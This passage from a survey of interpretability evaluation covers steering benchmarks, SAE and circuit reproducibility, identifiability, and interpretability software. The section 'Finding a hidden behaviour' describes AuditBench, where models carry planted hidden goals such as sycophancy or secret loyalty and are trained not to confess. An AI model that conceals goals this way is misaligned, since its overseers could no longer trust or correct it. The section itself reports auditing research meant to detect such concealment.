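Difference in means is the simplest of the methods that use activations. It subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and the resulting direction can be used both to detect the concept and to steer the model. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one direction for both tasks at once.

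How well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. The probe is practically tied for first place in detection but steers worse than an SAE feature. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples instead of by its description raises its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers its steering score. Detection measures only correlation, so a direction that separates the texts well may not make the model write about the concept.

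Word counts, a baseline that uses nothing from inside Gemma, detect concepts almost as well as the best methods. Wu and colleagues note that this baseline relies on statistical patterns in the machine-written texts, so a high detection score here is weak evidence that a method has found anything in the model. Prompting, another baseline, is by far the best way to steer Gemma-2-9B. It scores about 1.07 at both layers, while ReFT-r1 scores 0.63 and 0.40. Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 is much smaller on Gemma-2-2B.

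The low detection scores for the gradient methods probably understate how much these methods reveal about a concept. Gradient times input scores 0.246, far below chance, so it usually ranks the texts in the wrong order. Reversing its ranking would give 0.754, better than an SAE feature chosen by its description. The method evidently returns some information about the concept, but converting its token scores into a score for the whole text reverses the ranking. Testing usefulness still requires converting results when the job demands a particular format.

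### A partial defence of sparse autoencoders

The AxBench scores for SAEs also depend on the descriptions of the features. If a feature represents baseball but someone has labelled it "sports equipment", it will do badly at steering towards sports equipment. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active on most posts with that tag and few others, discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, SAEs came close to the published score for LoRA but still fell short of prompting.

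Because of this selection, the two studies address different questions. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and measured how well each method could steer towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that were likely to steer well and then tested those. Their result is good evidence that SAEs contain some effective controls, but a developer who needs to control one particular concept may not find it among the 50. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They write that AxBench used a single strength for all features, but the AxBench paper reports choosing the strength for each concept.

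Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a direction represents baseball, but it matters little to someone who just wants a poem about baseball, since she can use the prompt.

*SAEBench* (2025) applies the same idea within one family of methods. It tests sparse autoencoders on tasks such as making a model forget something or removing a spurious correlation. It also measures how well they reconstruct activations, since better reconstruction may not lead to better results on a task. ConSim provides an example with SVD, which has the lowest squared reconstruction error of any linear method for a given number of components. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues report that SVD did well on several standard metrics but came last in helping the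 user predict the classifier's output. Reconstruction is still worth measuring, because usefulness tended to rise with faithfulness to the activations across all their methods. Usefulness also tended to fall as the concepts became more complex.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to what a safety team might do. The researchers trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent tries to find each model's hidden behaviour with whichever tools the researchers give it. Because the agent and the models stay the same, the researchers can compare tools with quite different outputs by how often the agent succeeds.

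The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts that might provoke the behaviour in the model under investigation. This requires no access to activations. Prompting also beat the methods that change activations in AxBench. Internal methods may still be useful for audits, because a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger might leave a trace in the activations even if thousands of varied prompts fail to provoke it.

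Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the models. Behaviours were easier to find in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and harder to find in models that had been better trained not to confess. Any ranking of tools may therefore depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours.

### Whose skill the score measures

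How useful an explanation is depends on both the method and the user. In a hypothetical test, an interpretability researcher predicts a model's behavior correctly 70% of the time unaided, 85% with a circuit diagram and 78% with a written summary. A product developer scores 60%, 60% and 75% under the same conditions. The diagram helps the researcher more than the summary does (15 points against 8), but only the summary helps the developer (15 points).

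Real language models differ in this way too. Of the four that Poché, Jourdan and colleagues used in their main comparison, three gained slightly from explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern. Hong and Roth repeated part of their test with DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini. The chain of thought still ranked first, but its gain for Llama fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points. In a second test, they trained small models on the explanations instead of showing the explanations at prediction time. The two tests agreed most about chains of thought, but their results were weakly or even negatively correlated for the attribution templates, so an explanation that helps a reader may be poor training material.

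A tool can also do well on its own but badly when an agent uses it. Suppose one tool lists twenty possible hidden behaviours and always includes the right one, while another makes a single guess and is right 30% of the time. A researcher who knows the answer might give the first tool full marks. An agent that can't test the candidates and picks one at random succeeds 5% of the time with the first tool and 30% with the second. An agent that can test all twenty does better with the first. Researchers therefore need to test the tool and the agent together, and to repeat the test when they change the agent.

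### Proxy tasks or a complete explanation

Some researchers think interpretability should be judged mainly by jobs like these. They call these jobs proxy tasks because each stands in for a problem that developers expect to face later but can't yet test directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in 2025. Barez and colleagues call the approach pragmatic interpretability and contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism.

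The best argument for proxy tasks is that they can show a researcher is wrong. Lists of SAE features with plausible descriptions look like progress, but AxBench showed that a prompt would steer the model better, which researchers could not have learned from the lists alone. MIB's test of SAE features against raw coordinates was similarly disappointing. Someone who wants a complete explanation has no equally clear way to measure her progress. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and that components outside it may handle unusual cases, but nobody can say in advance whether the missing part matters.

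Conversely, a useful result can misdescribe the mechanism. For example, most claims in the activation descriptions that Lek and colleagues tested were unsupported or contradicted by the text, but the descriptions were still useful to a judge. An inaccurate explanation may also stop being useful when conditions change. The explanation "The classifier chooses 'dentist' whenever a text mentions teeth" could predict nearly every output on a set of professional biographies but fail on a biography of an orthodontist's patient. A researcher who knew how the classifier combined evidence would have predicted this failure.

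Proxy tasks are also limited to problems that someone has thought of. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are known in advance, so the agent's answers can be marked. A developer about to release a model wants to know whether it has any hidden behaviour at all, and an agent that finds nothing reassures her only if it would have found whatever was there. A complete explanation of the model would answer her question directly. But a circuit that leaves out 20% to 40% of the variation in one known behaviour is far from complete, so ambitious interpretability can't yet reassure her either.

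The case for proxy tasks is therefore stronger for a developer choosing a tool today, provided that the task resembles her own and the comparison includes prompting and other simple baselines. Researchers can test how much resemblance is enough. AuditBench includes models trained with several techniques, so researchers could rank the tools on the models trained on documents and check whether the same tools perform best on the models trained on demonstrations. If the order changed, a ranking based on planted behaviours would be a poor guide to behaviours that nobody planted.

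## Why the same method gives different results in different hands

Two researchers who apply the same method to the same model can get different neurons, features or circuits. Whether that is a problem depends on what the second researcher was trying to repeat. She can rerun the original code with the same data and settings. She can reimplement the method from its published description and apply it to the same model and data. Or she can retest the claim on other prompts, on another model or with another method.

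Suppose a paper reports that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small has a patching score of 0.2 on the Mary and John sentence. A rerun should give 0.2, and so should a reimplementation if the paper describes the method completely. A researcher who repeats the test on Llama has no reason to expect 0.2 from its head 9.9, because the shared number doesn't mean the two heads do the same thing. The researcher would have to look for heads in Llama that play the same role.

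A missing file, an unrecorded seed or a changed library is more likely to stop a rerun than a difference in input format, because the original data already fit the code. The main problem for reimplementations is unreported settings. For example, the patch in the patching experiment lowered the logit difference by 1.4. Dividing by the gap of 7.0 between the two prompts gives 0.2, but dividing by the original logit difference of 3.5 gives 0.4. A "normalised effect" reported in a paper could be either figure.

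Input formats matter most when researchers retest a claim. A claim based on pairs of aligned prompts needs new pairs for every new task, and the rule "exchange the two names" doesn't determine what should replace "the Eiffel Tower" in a prompt. A researcher who uses a probe instead needs labelled sentences, so she changes both the method and the data, and either change could explain a different result.

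### A new random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which are determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in this seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the activations of the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

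The features of an autoencoder have no fixed order, so feature 300 in one need not match feature 300 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. They ran it twice, once on the vectors that detect the features and once on the vectors that write them into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

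The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more autoencoders on Pythia increased the share of features with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it identified the texts that activate the feature. Yet this feature had a similarity of only 0.10 to the one it was matched with in the other autoencoder. On average, though, features that recurred across more seeds had better descriptions.

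Two autoencoders can learn different features from the same model and both be accurate. Suppose a model represents each object as a vector like (1, −1, 1), whose entries stand for colour, shape and size, with two options for each. One autoencoder could learn six features, such as "red" and "large", and add up three of them for each object. Another could learn eight, such as "large red square", and use one at a time. Both would reconstruct every object perfectly, but the similarity between a feature of one and a feature of the other is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, so none would count as shared.

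The share of features that autoencoders have in common also depends on how they are built and trained. It rose with longer training and fell when the autoencoders had more features or more features active at once. Autoencoders with an older sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features were shared on GPT-2, but they used smaller autoencoders of the older type.

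Training every autoencoder from the same seed can hide the problem. Another team had matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers at DeepMind that every autoencoder in it started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on that shared seed.

A claim that a model lacks a feature is much weaker than a claim that it has one. If one autoencoder contains no feature for deception, another trained with a different random seed might. A researcher who finds such a feature can test it by intervention, even if no other autoencoder contains it.

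### A new sample of prompts

Attribution scores used for circuit discovery depend on which prompts the researcher uses, even though the method needs no random initial weights. In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) scored edges with EAP-IG on ten samples of the same task. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. On multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, 6.5% did. Their BlackboxNLP entry kept only edges with a consistent sign.

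To filter such edges, they used bootstrapping. From a dataset of N prompts, they drew N prompts at random with replacement, so that some occurred twice and others not at all, and they repeated this ten times. For each edge, they calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its ten scores, and then the interval

μ ± 1.96 × σ / √10

They kept the edge if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold on one side.

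This filter is more lenient than it looks. Suppose an edge's scores have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04 across ten resamples, and the threshold is zero. The interval runs from 0.005 to 0.055, so the edge passes. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 23% of resampled datasets would give the edge a negative score. The standard deviation across resamples estimates how much the average score would change with a new set of prompts. Dividing it by √10 instead estimates the uncertainty in the mean of the ten resamples. Running more resamples would shrink the interval without making the edge more stable.

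On the validation prompts, the filter raised CPR, MIB's score for finding components that help the model, in all six combinations of model and task. But it worsened CMD, which measures distance from the model's own behaviour, in four of the six. On the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. This fits the earlier worry that such a filter also removes edges the model uses on some prompts.

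### How far whole circuits move

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how such variation affects complete circuits. It studied GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 on three tasks: the Mary and John task, choosing a singular or plural verb, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt.

In one study, researchers computed exact patching scores for every edge of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. An edge's score often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

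This spread alone needn't make circuits unstable. If an edge's score has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 0.01. But building a circuit requires a cutoff, and when many edges have averages close to it, a small shift in the scores can replace many of them.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each resample to find a circuit. They measured stability as the average IoU (shared edges divided by distinct edges across both circuits) over all pairs of circuits. Suppose three resamples each give a circuit of ten edges, and the three pairs share nine, eight and seven edges. The IoUs are 9/11, 8/12 and 7/13, so the stability is their average, 0.67.

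These are the averages over models and tasks, together with two other ways of changing the data:

| Change to the data | Stability | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges share 72 edges if their IoU is 0.561, and 89 if it is 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts than single edges are to sampling. The paraphrase row is weak evidence for this, because it leaves out the verb task, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Leaving it out probably improves the row's results, since the circuits for that task disagreed with the model on about three quarters of the prompts in the one model for which the main results list the task separately.

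Settings can change a circuit even more. On the task with years, the researchers tried seven configurations in the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each circuit with the most typical one, which had 28 edges and came from filling in averages. Using counterfactual values instead gave 16 edges and an IoU of 0.571. That is 16/28, so the larger circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one and differs only in having 12 more.

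This doesn't explain the effect of a second change. When the researchers also combined the scores by median instead of by sum, they got ten edges, only three of which are in the typical circuit (an IoU of 3/35, or 0.086). A few very large scores raise an edge's sum but barely affect its median, so the two settings select different kinds of edge.

The results for the Mary and John task in the same model are less informative. The circuits had between three and twelve edges, so swapping a single edge could halve the IoU. They also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, which makes them too inaccurate to rely on even if they are stable.

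Stability was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. When the researchers corrupted prompts with noise, as causal tracing does, stability also depended on the noise level. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a level of about 0.2.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if it reaches a stability of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Readers would also need to know the circuit's size, because large circuits can reach this threshold more easily. Two random halves of a model's edges have an IoU of about 0.33, whereas two random selections of 1% have an IoU of about 0.005.

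### Several explanations that fit equally well

The typical circuit for the task with years and the ten-edge circuit share only three edges, yet they match the model on 81% and 80% of the prompts. More data might lead the two configurations to the same circuit. But the model might also contain several circuits that each pass the test. In that case no amount of data would single one out, and the circuit would not be what statisticians call identifiable.

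Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as

(A or B) and not (A and B)

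(A and not B) or (B and not A)

An explanation has to state which of these the network uses and where.

The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count activations above 0.25 as "true", the neuron computes "or", but if we set the threshold at 0.75, it computes "and". Both readings fit the neuron perfectly, and the later neurons may allow a consistent reading either way. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

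Starting from the algorithm didn't solve the problem. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and, for each one, looked for neurons whose values they could swap with exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search is based on the same test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

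It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language model must handle far more inputs, but it also has far more parts that an explanation could use. The researchers tried a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

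Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps control it. The other is to set stricter criteria, for example that an explanation must account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because many are equally simple and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

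Two careful researchers can therefore reach incompatible conclusions without either making a mistake. The instability of circuits in Llama is consistent with this, but Méloux, Portet and Peyrard stress that it isn't proof, since small samples and approximate scores could produce the same pattern. A researcher can partly tell these causes apart by adding prompts and using exact patching. If the circuits then converge, the disagreement was noise from the small samples or approximate scores.

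### Verdicts on four families of methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretation could become a way of evaluating models if it met three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small changes. It is predictive if it anticipates how the model will behave in new conditions. They conclude that none of four families of methods meets all three:

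| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

(Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on concepts that experts have labelled.)

The general conclusion is plausible, but the paper gives no procedure for assigning its verdicts, and several of them depend on what "reproducible" means. Attention weights follow directly from the model and the prompt, so a rerun returns the same weights apart from rounding. The paper's "No" for attention weights therefore makes sense only for claims about what the weights mean. Changing the seed also hardly affects a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, because there is normally one best solution, but the probe can still fail on new data.

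In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and a neuron is active whenever it does so. In the training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". A probe trained on this data would have the same ambiguity. Lee and colleagues first require a reproducible interpretation to hold outside the training data, which would rule out at least one of the two readings. Later they write that both readings are reproducible and that only predictions can decide between them. By the first, stricter definition, probing doesn't deserve an unqualified "Yes" for reproducibility.

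The paper's "No" for sparse autoencoders is well supported, but not by the citation to Paulo and Belrose. The paper cites them to show that features depend on the training data, when they kept the data fixed and varied the seed. Better evidence comes from another study it cites, in which a feature for refusing requests, found in activations from chat text, failed to generalise when the model read ordinary web text. However, "No" is too sweeping for features that recur across training runs. A researcher could train several autoencoders and make claims only about features that all of them contain.

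Falsifiability is a property of claims, so it is hard to assign to a whole family of methods. The claim "Head 9.9 helps because it copies the name it attends to" is based partly on attention, and an ablation could refute it. Neither a heat map nor a list of SAE features can be refuted when presented without such a claim. The table also omits circuits, although there is now detailed evidence about their stability.

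### Agents that retest claims

Wang and colleagues, who used their agent system Mechanist to study beliefs in language models, also tested whether agents can reproduce interpretability research. They chose 16 recent papers on nine topics and gave each agent only the claim, without the paper or its code. The agents had to design their own experiments, so this was a retest rather than a rerun or a reimplementation.

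Three human experts and two language models graded the agents' work. The experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for designing the experiment, 92.2% for carrying it out and 86.5% for analysing the results. These scores were about 9% to 13% higher than those of Claude Code, a general programming agent, and 31% to 38% higher than those of AI Scientist, an earlier research agent. Mechanist's scores varied by topic, from 90.3% on models that handle images as well as text to 67.4% on safety. The language models' scores differed less between agents, but they also ranked Mechanist first on all four criteria.

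These percentages measure the quality of the work. An agent whose results contradicted the paper could still get credit for a plausible explanation of the difference, so a score of 86.5% for analysis doesn't show how many of the 16 claims are true.

The test also can't show how completely papers describe their methods, because the agents never saw the descriptions. To find out, one could give one copy of an agent only a paper's text and another copy both the text and the code, then compare how closely each matches the published numbers. A large gap would mean the text leaves out settings that the code contains.

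The test does show that a claim alone determines little about how to test it. One steering experiment called for Recursive Feature Machines. Mechanist used this method, but Claude Code substituted a simpler one that adds the difference between two sets of activations. Mechanist also tuned the strength of its interventions on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed strength. If the two agents had reached different conclusions about the claim, nobody could have known whether the claim was wrong or the experiment was flawed. AI Scientist often failed for reasons unrelated to interpretability, such as missing software and unusual file layouts, which also obstruct ordinary reruns.

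### What a paper has to publish

Sharing code solves only part of the problem. Barez and colleagues, for instance, released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. These make reruns easy, but someone who wants to reimplement or retest a result needs to know which choices in the code matter. For the experiment on head 9.9, a complete record would include:

| Item | Entry | What could go wrong without it |
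|---|---|---|
| Data records | Every prompt and its answer, as tokens | Other names may split into several tokens |
| Counterfactuals | The second prompt for each record, and the rule for writing it | Three unrelated names would test a different contrast |
| Replacement values | The head's output on the counterfactual prompt | Zeros or averages can give another score |
| Positions | The final token only | Patching every position could include other effects |
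| Score | Change in logit difference, divided by the gap between the prompts | The result could be 0.4 instead of 0.2 |
| Seeds | Those for choosing prompts and for any noise or training | A rerun would use different data or weights |
| Code version | The exact version of the code and its libraries | Defaults and numerical details can change |

A paper should include the exact counterfactual prompts, so that readers can rerun or reimplement the experiment, along with the rule for writing more of them to retest it on new names. For a sparse autoencoder, it should include the trained weights as well as the seed, since few readers have the compute to repeat the training.

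According to Arad and colleagues, the benchmark MIB fixes the counterfactuals for the training and validation prompts as well as the test prompts. Anyone with a submitted circuit can evaluate it again under other settings. But the submitted file doesn't record how the team found the circuit, or whether different training prompts would have led to another one.

Publishing the edge scores for each prompt, instead of only their average, would fill part of this gap. For 1,000 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, at four bytes per score, the file would be about 130 megabytes. A reader could then resample the prompts and rebuild the circuit a hundred times to measure its stability, without running the model.

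## Software that puts several methods behind one interface

A researcher who wants to run five methods on three models could end up writing fifteen programs, each with its own bugs and unrecorded settings. Shared software can reduce this work by giving the parts of different models the same names, matching datasets to the methods that can use them, and presenting the results together, though few packages do all three.

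### One set of names for different models

Most researchers load open models through Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, where the same part has different names in different architectures. This is how a program refers to layer 5 or its output:

| Software | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| nnsight (Hugging Face's own names) | `transformer.h[5]` | `model.layers[5]` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` | `layers_output[5]` |
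| TransformerLens 3.0 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |

Until 2026, TransformerLens gave the parts of different models common names by reimplementing the models. Its developers wrote one transformer program, mapped every architecture onto it and loaded the published weights. The same patching code then worked on every supported model, but adding each new architecture took a lot of effort. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, adds that any difference from Hugging Face's version could cause bugs.

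nnsight keeps the original model and wraps it. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), the library wraps every module so that a researcher can reach its inputs, outputs and gradients. This preserves the original computation, but also the original names. pyvene is different again. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes it as a declarative framework for causal interventions, which means that the researcher specifies the intervention she wants instead of writing out the steps.

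Dumas' library, nnterp, adds common names to nnsight and covers more than 50 model variants. It also runs tests whenever someone loads a model, for example whether attention weights add up to 1 and whether interventions change the output. These tests are useful because the underlying software changes. Starting with version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a plain array of activations instead of a tuple containing it. Code that took the first item of a layer's output had previously gotten the activations for every prompt in a batch. After the change, the same code got only those for the first prompt, with no error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

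In April 2026, TransformerLens switched to wrapping as well. Version 3.0 keeps Hugging Face's model and uses an adapter for each architecture to translate the names. Larson reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. The old loader still works, but the next major version will remove it, according to the *Model Tables* page.

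In November 2025, nnterp did not yet have a common name for the activations inside an MLP, which are the neurons that Knowledge Neurons scores. A researcher could still reach them through nnsight, but only by using each architecture's own names. TransformerLens 3.0's developers were still working out how to spread a model over several GPUs.

### How a library can change the result

Dumas argues that reimplementing a model introduces a numerical mismatch, but doesn't measure it. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page gives a standard deviation of around 0.002 for the size of the error in Mixtral's logits in half precision. Each layer of Mixtral has several MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts are almost tied, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model uses.

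An error of 0.002 in a logit difference changes the ratio of two probabilities by 0.2%. That wouldn't matter for a head that moves the logit difference by 1.4, but it could reorder edges with nearly equal scores. The standard deviation also doesn't show the largest errors, which are the most likely to indicate that the model switched experts.

Deliberate changes to the weights can matter much more. By default, the old TransformerLens loader centred the unembedding matrix, which subtracts the average logit from every logit. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, and the probabilities stay the same. But suppose a head adds 3 to every logit. Direct attribution to the "Mary" logit gives this head a score of 3 with the original weights and 0 with the centred ones. Attribution to the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits gives 0 in both cases.

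The old loader also centred each vector that a component writes to the residual stream, so (3, 1, 2) became (1, −1, 0). This doesn't affect GPT-2's output, because layer normalisation subtracts the average anyway, but a probe trained on one version of the vectors can fail on the other. For example, a probe that adds the first two entries gets 4 from the original vector and 0 from the centred one.

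The new loader makes neither change unless the researcher asks for it. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour, and a compatibility mode restores the old processing. Two researchers can therefore both write that they analysed GPT-2 small "with TransformerLens" when they analysed different activations. Some methods also require particular settings. The Tuned Lens applies the final layer normalisation itself, so a tutorial for its package turns off another default, which merges that normalisation into the unembedding.

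A loader can undo the very change to a model that a researcher wants to study. Layer normalisation divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is normally tiny. With variances of 4 and 100, the divisors are about 2 and 10. If ε is 10¹², both divisors are about a million, so the divisor effectively stops depending on the input and the layer no longer normalises. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes code for loading such a model into the older TransformerLens. The library overwrote ε, so the code resets it and then prints logits from both versions of the model to check that they match.

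A wrapped model may not match the original either, since an adapter can contain mistakes. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* guide tells developers to compare the wrapped model with Hugging Face's outputs one component at a time, and to look for the bug at the first point where they differ. A user can do a simpler check by comparing the two versions' logits on a few of her own prompts before interpreting anything.

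### Libraries for token scores and concepts

Inseq and Interpreto offer ready-made methods as well as access to the model. Inseq, released in 2023, computes attribution scores for models that generate text. Liu and colleagues call it relatively generic but list it as accepting only one input format. They were comparing it with their own software, Know-MRI, so their assessment isn't neutral.

*Interpreto* (2025) presents a newer library with two modules. The attribution module takes a model and a text and returns a score for each token or word. It supports text classifiers and models that predict the next token. The concept module needs a whole dataset of activations, which it collects by splitting the model at a chosen layer. It then learns recurring patterns in the activations, interprets each pattern, and estimates how much each one matters for the predictions. It also supports models that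 fill in masked words and models that turn one text into another, such as translators.

The developers tested more than 15 architectures and checked the explanations on models they had built by hand, where they knew the right answer. These tests are good evidence that the code computes what it should, but they can't show that a correctly computed score is a good explanation of a trained model.

Interpreto depends on nnsight and, for most models, on Transformers. A change like the one in Transformers 4.54 can therefore affect people who use Interpreto only for word scores, so they should record the versions of all three libraries.

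### Matching data to methods

Know-MRI handles the second job, matching data to methods. Each dataset declares the fields it supplies, and each method declares the fields it needs. The software offers a method if

fields the method needs ⊆ fields the dataset supplies

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Known-1000 supplies six fields: `prompt`, `prompts`, `ground_truth`, `triple_subject`, `triple_relation` and `triple_object`. Knowledge Neurons needs `prompts` (the rewordings) and `ground_truth` (the answer). Both are among the six, so Know-MRI offers the method.

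The software probably would not match Knowledge Neurons with Imdb, a collection of film reviews. Liu and colleagues describe Imdb's records as direct prompts, unlike the structured records of Known-1000. Each review has a rating but no paraphrases, so the dataset would probably declare only `prompt` and `ground_truth`. Knowledge Neurons also needs `prompts`.

A user could get around this by putting each review into a list of one and calling the list `prompts`. The match would then succeed, but Knowledge Neurons would have no paraphrases to check its neurons against. The rule checks only that a field exists, not whether its contents suit the method or whether the model can answer the question. If Llama2-7B has never learned who made MacApp, the record still has every field and the method returns a ranked list of neurons.

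Know-MRI covers 13 datasets, nine model architectures and 11 methods, including self-explanation, attention weights, causal tracing and circuits. To add a method, a user wraps it in a function and lists its fields. This design is sensible because someone who adds a dataset doesn't have to know which methods exist.

Ten researchers also rated the software, but that is a small sample. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.3, so a lead of half a point over another tool could easily be chance. Ratings also measure users' opinions of a tool, so a better test would give people models with known faults and count how many faults they find with Know-MRI and with separate programs.

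### When the software rewrites the question

Users don't always type a prompt in the form a method needs. Know-MRI uses GPT-4o to rewrite the input into the expected form, and a search model, BGE-base, to look for related knowledge in the existing datasets. Liu and colleagues give the example "I'm curious about 'MacApp, a product created by Apple'". The corresponding record in Known-1000 has the prompt "MacApp, a product created by" and the answer "Apple".

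The explanation then concerns the model's response to the record. That suits someone who wants to know how the model stores the fact, but it can mislead someone investigating a particular output. Suppose a user asks a model "Who made MacApp, Microsoft or Apple?" and it wrongly answers "Microsoft". Given the rewritten prompt, the model might correctly continue with "Apple". The software would then explain a correct answer to a user who asked about a wrong one, and the prompt would no longer contain the mention of Microsoft that may have caused the error.

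The user can detect this by running the model on both versions of the prompt and comparing the answers. Even if the answers match, the model may have reached them differently. Anyone who publishes a result should include the rewritten prompt, since GPT-4o may rewrite the same question differently next time.

### Results on one screen

Know-MRI presents its results in one interface, with a short template that explains how to read each kind of result. It also makes methods with the same type of output easy to compare. For example, Knowledge Neurons and FINE both list neurons, and their lists for MacApp shared one neuron. This saves work, but it doesn't put the results on one scale.

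Heat maps can hide how large a method's scores are. Suppose causal tracing gives three tokens scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.002, while integrated gradients gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.06. Plotting software often divides each set of scores by its largest value, so both sets become 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the two heat maps look identical. But restoring the highest-scoring token in causal tracing recovered only two percentage points of probability, which may be too little to interpret.

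A shared colour scale would leave the first map almost blank and still wouldn't make the scores comparable, because the two methods measure different quantities. The display should therefore show the unit and the largest raw value next to each map.

### Assistants that choose the method

With some newer tools, the user asks a question in ordinary language and the software picks the method. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat assistant with four modules. Two of them, BertViz and TransformerLens, show what happens inside a model. The third retrieves research papers, and the fourth scores the model's outputs for toxicity and bias. A router turns the user's question into a vector and sends the question to the module whose description has the most similar vector.

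This differs from Know-MRI's rule because some module is always the most similar. If a user asks which training documents a model's false claim came from, a router without a minimum score would still choose a module, even though none of the four can identify those documents. Overlap is also a problem, since BertViz and TransformerLens can both display attention. Prasai and colleagues list better routing between overlapping tasks as future work, and they report no evaluation of the system.

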